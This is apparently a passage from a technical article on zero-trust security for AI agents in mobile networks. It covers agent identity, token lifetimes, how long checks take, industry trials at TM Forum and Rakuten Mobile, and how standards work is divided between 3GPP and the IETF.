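A SIM works well when one operator vouches for one subscriber, but it is less useful when an agent meets another from a different country that has no record of the first agent's operator. *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network* (Duan, 2026) proposes combining 3GPP's SIM-based authentication with the decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials that some agent protocols use. A computer at the edge of the mobile network would look up an agent's identifier and check its credentials locally, so that agents from different organisations wouldn't each need a separate security system on top of the network.

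Duan writes that future specialized hardware could do the check "within microseconds", but the paper reports no test. Even if the signature check were that fast, the edge computer would still need current keys and revocation data, and fetching those from elsewhere takes much longer than a few microseconds.

Duan also suggests running small language models at the edge to monitor for hijacked agents and immediately withdraw their network resources. A false alarm could cut off a legitimate agent mid-task, so the models' error rate would matter as much as their speed.

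### Automated loops, a trial and an operator's tools

Operators already use automated loops that measure the network, choose a change, carry it out and measure again. ETSI, a European standards body, has a report on the security of these loops, GR ZSM 017. The report applies NIST's zero-trust principles to the loops, according to Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026) in *6G*. This is sensible because a loop can repeat a mistake faster than a person can notice it. For example, if false measurements make a quiet radio cell look crowded, the loop may keep moving capacity there, and every command it sends will have a valid signature. ETSI publishes such reports as guidance, so operators don't have to follow it.

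A project at TM Forum, an industry association for telecom companies, lets only approved agents into the network, checks each action against a policy, makes the agents' behaviour visible and keeps evidence of critical decisions. The team publicly demonstrated agents joining such a system and working under its controls at the association's DTW Ignite event in 2026, and won an award. The project aims to bring agents into supervised production within hours. TM Forum's account gives no figures for delays, blocked attacks or legitimate actions refused by mistake, so the demonstration mainly shows that the parts can work together.

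Soldani and colleagues at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile describe agents that use MCP tools in a real network. The agents diagnose and repair faults in the radio network and then verify the result. They also investigate problems with the system that carries calls and messages. Both examples come from the company's own records, not controlled experiments. The larger platform around them, which would include workload identities and stricter checks for riskier actions, is still a concept, and its security and speed have not been tested.

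| Work | Status | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5G rules for access between functions | Standard | In the specification that vendors follow |
| 3GPP's two zero-trust studies | Studies | Agreement on logging, no new binding rules for enforcement |
| ETSI's report on automated loops | Published guidance | Not a test of a working system |
| 6G designs with agents in the core | Under study | No agreed design |
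| Agent requests over phone signalling | Idea | None |
| Trust scores by context | Idea | None |
| SIM authentication with decentralised credentials | Idea | None |
| TM Forum's zero-trust agents | Demonstration | No published measurements |
| Rakuten Mobile's agents with MCP tools | Two uses in a real network | Company records, no controlled test |

### The time available for checks

*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) warns against copying zero trust directly from office networks to radio networks, because the checks have to keep up with the radio. It is hard to judge from the published work whether they can, because neither 3GPP's studies nor the 2026 proposals give measured times for verifying a token's signature or getting a new token from the NRF.

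3GPP says that token requests cause little traffic compared with service requests, so short token lifetimes should have little effect on performance. It gives no numbers, but simple arithmetic supports the claim. If a function sends 1,000 requests a second to one kind of producer, it needs one new token for every 300,000 requests when tokens last five minutes, and one for every 60,000 when they last one minute. If it needed a new token for each request, the NRF would have to answer 1,000 token requests a second from this function alone, and each service request would have to wait for its token.

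Checking a token the function already has takes much less work, because the producer can verify the signature itself. The best available comparison is the *AIP* test, from outside telecom, in which identity checks added 2.35 milliseconds. This figure is for a chain of agents on ordinary computers, so it is only a rough guide to a single check in a mobile core.

The time limits differ widely between tasks:

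| Task | Typical time available | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| An agent interprets a request and makes a plan | Seconds | A new token and a full policy check for every action |
| Software adjusts a group of radio cells | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | A local check with a stored token and a policy prepared in advance |
| A radio mast decides which phone transmits next | About 1 millisecond or less | Only limits set beforehand |

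Alice's request for priority belongs in the first row, where the language model takes far longer than the security checks, so there is little reason to skip a check to save time. Faster tasks leave much less time for checks. Soldani and colleagues mention targets below 10 milliseconds for running AI at the edge of the network, and checks taking 2.35 milliseconds would use almost a quarter of that.

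No agent or policy server can approve each decision a radio mast makes. The operator can instead check the priority change once, when the policy function makes it, and let the mast apply it within fixed limits until it expires. Cho and colleagues suggest a similar division for their scores, in which slower software with a view of the whole network would set the thresholds and software close to the radio would compare the scores with them.

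An operator could replace these estimates with measurements fairly easily. It would replay a busy day's signalling in a test network with tokens that last an hour, then five minutes, then a single request, and record the slowest 1% of requests and the number of legitimate requests that failed in each run. It would then take over one function and time how long the others kept answering it after the NRF stopped issuing it tokens. Switching off the NRF for a minute would show how much the shorter lifetimes reduce reliability.

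### What 3GPP and the IETF leave to each other

3GPP already borrows much of its security technology from the IETF, including TLS, OAuth and the JWT format. It decides which function plays which role and what the token must contain. Duan expects a similar division of work for agents, with 3GPP defining the requirements and the architecture, and the IETF, the World Wide Web Consortium and open-source projects supplying the protocols that agents use to communicate.

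Shuang and Menghan sort the interfaces in more detail. Their draft reflects the view of two engineers and neither organisation has adopted it, but it gives the clearest picture of who is waiting for whom:

| Interface | Who would define the protocol |
|---|---|
| Between a translator and the ordinary network functions | 3GPP |
| Between planning and executing agents in the core | IETF |
| Between the operator's agents and an outside company's | IETF |
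| Between a phone's agent and the core | IETF or 3GPP, depending on the design |
| Discovery of agents across networks, including roaming | IETF or 3GPP |
| Identifiers that an outside server gives to agents | Possibly the IETF |

In their July 2026 draft, Shuang and Menghan don't expect 3GPP to adopt the existing open-source agent protocols directly, because mobile networks need more stability and compatibility with older equipment. The draft's section on candidate protocols was still blank when it was published. Operators may not wait for an alternative, since Rakuten Mobile's agents already use MCP.

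Duan worries that the two sides are working with too little coordination. The clearest example is the authority behind Alice's request. The IETF's delegation drafts provide ways to record that an agent acts for a person, but they generally assume that an authorization server can already identify both. 3GPP can identify Alice's subscription through her SIM, but hasn't settled how to identify her agent or what the agent may ask for. To connect the two, someone has to define a token that the operator issues after checking the SIM and that names the subscriber, the agent and the permitted change. The policy function would also need a rule requiring it to read those fields.
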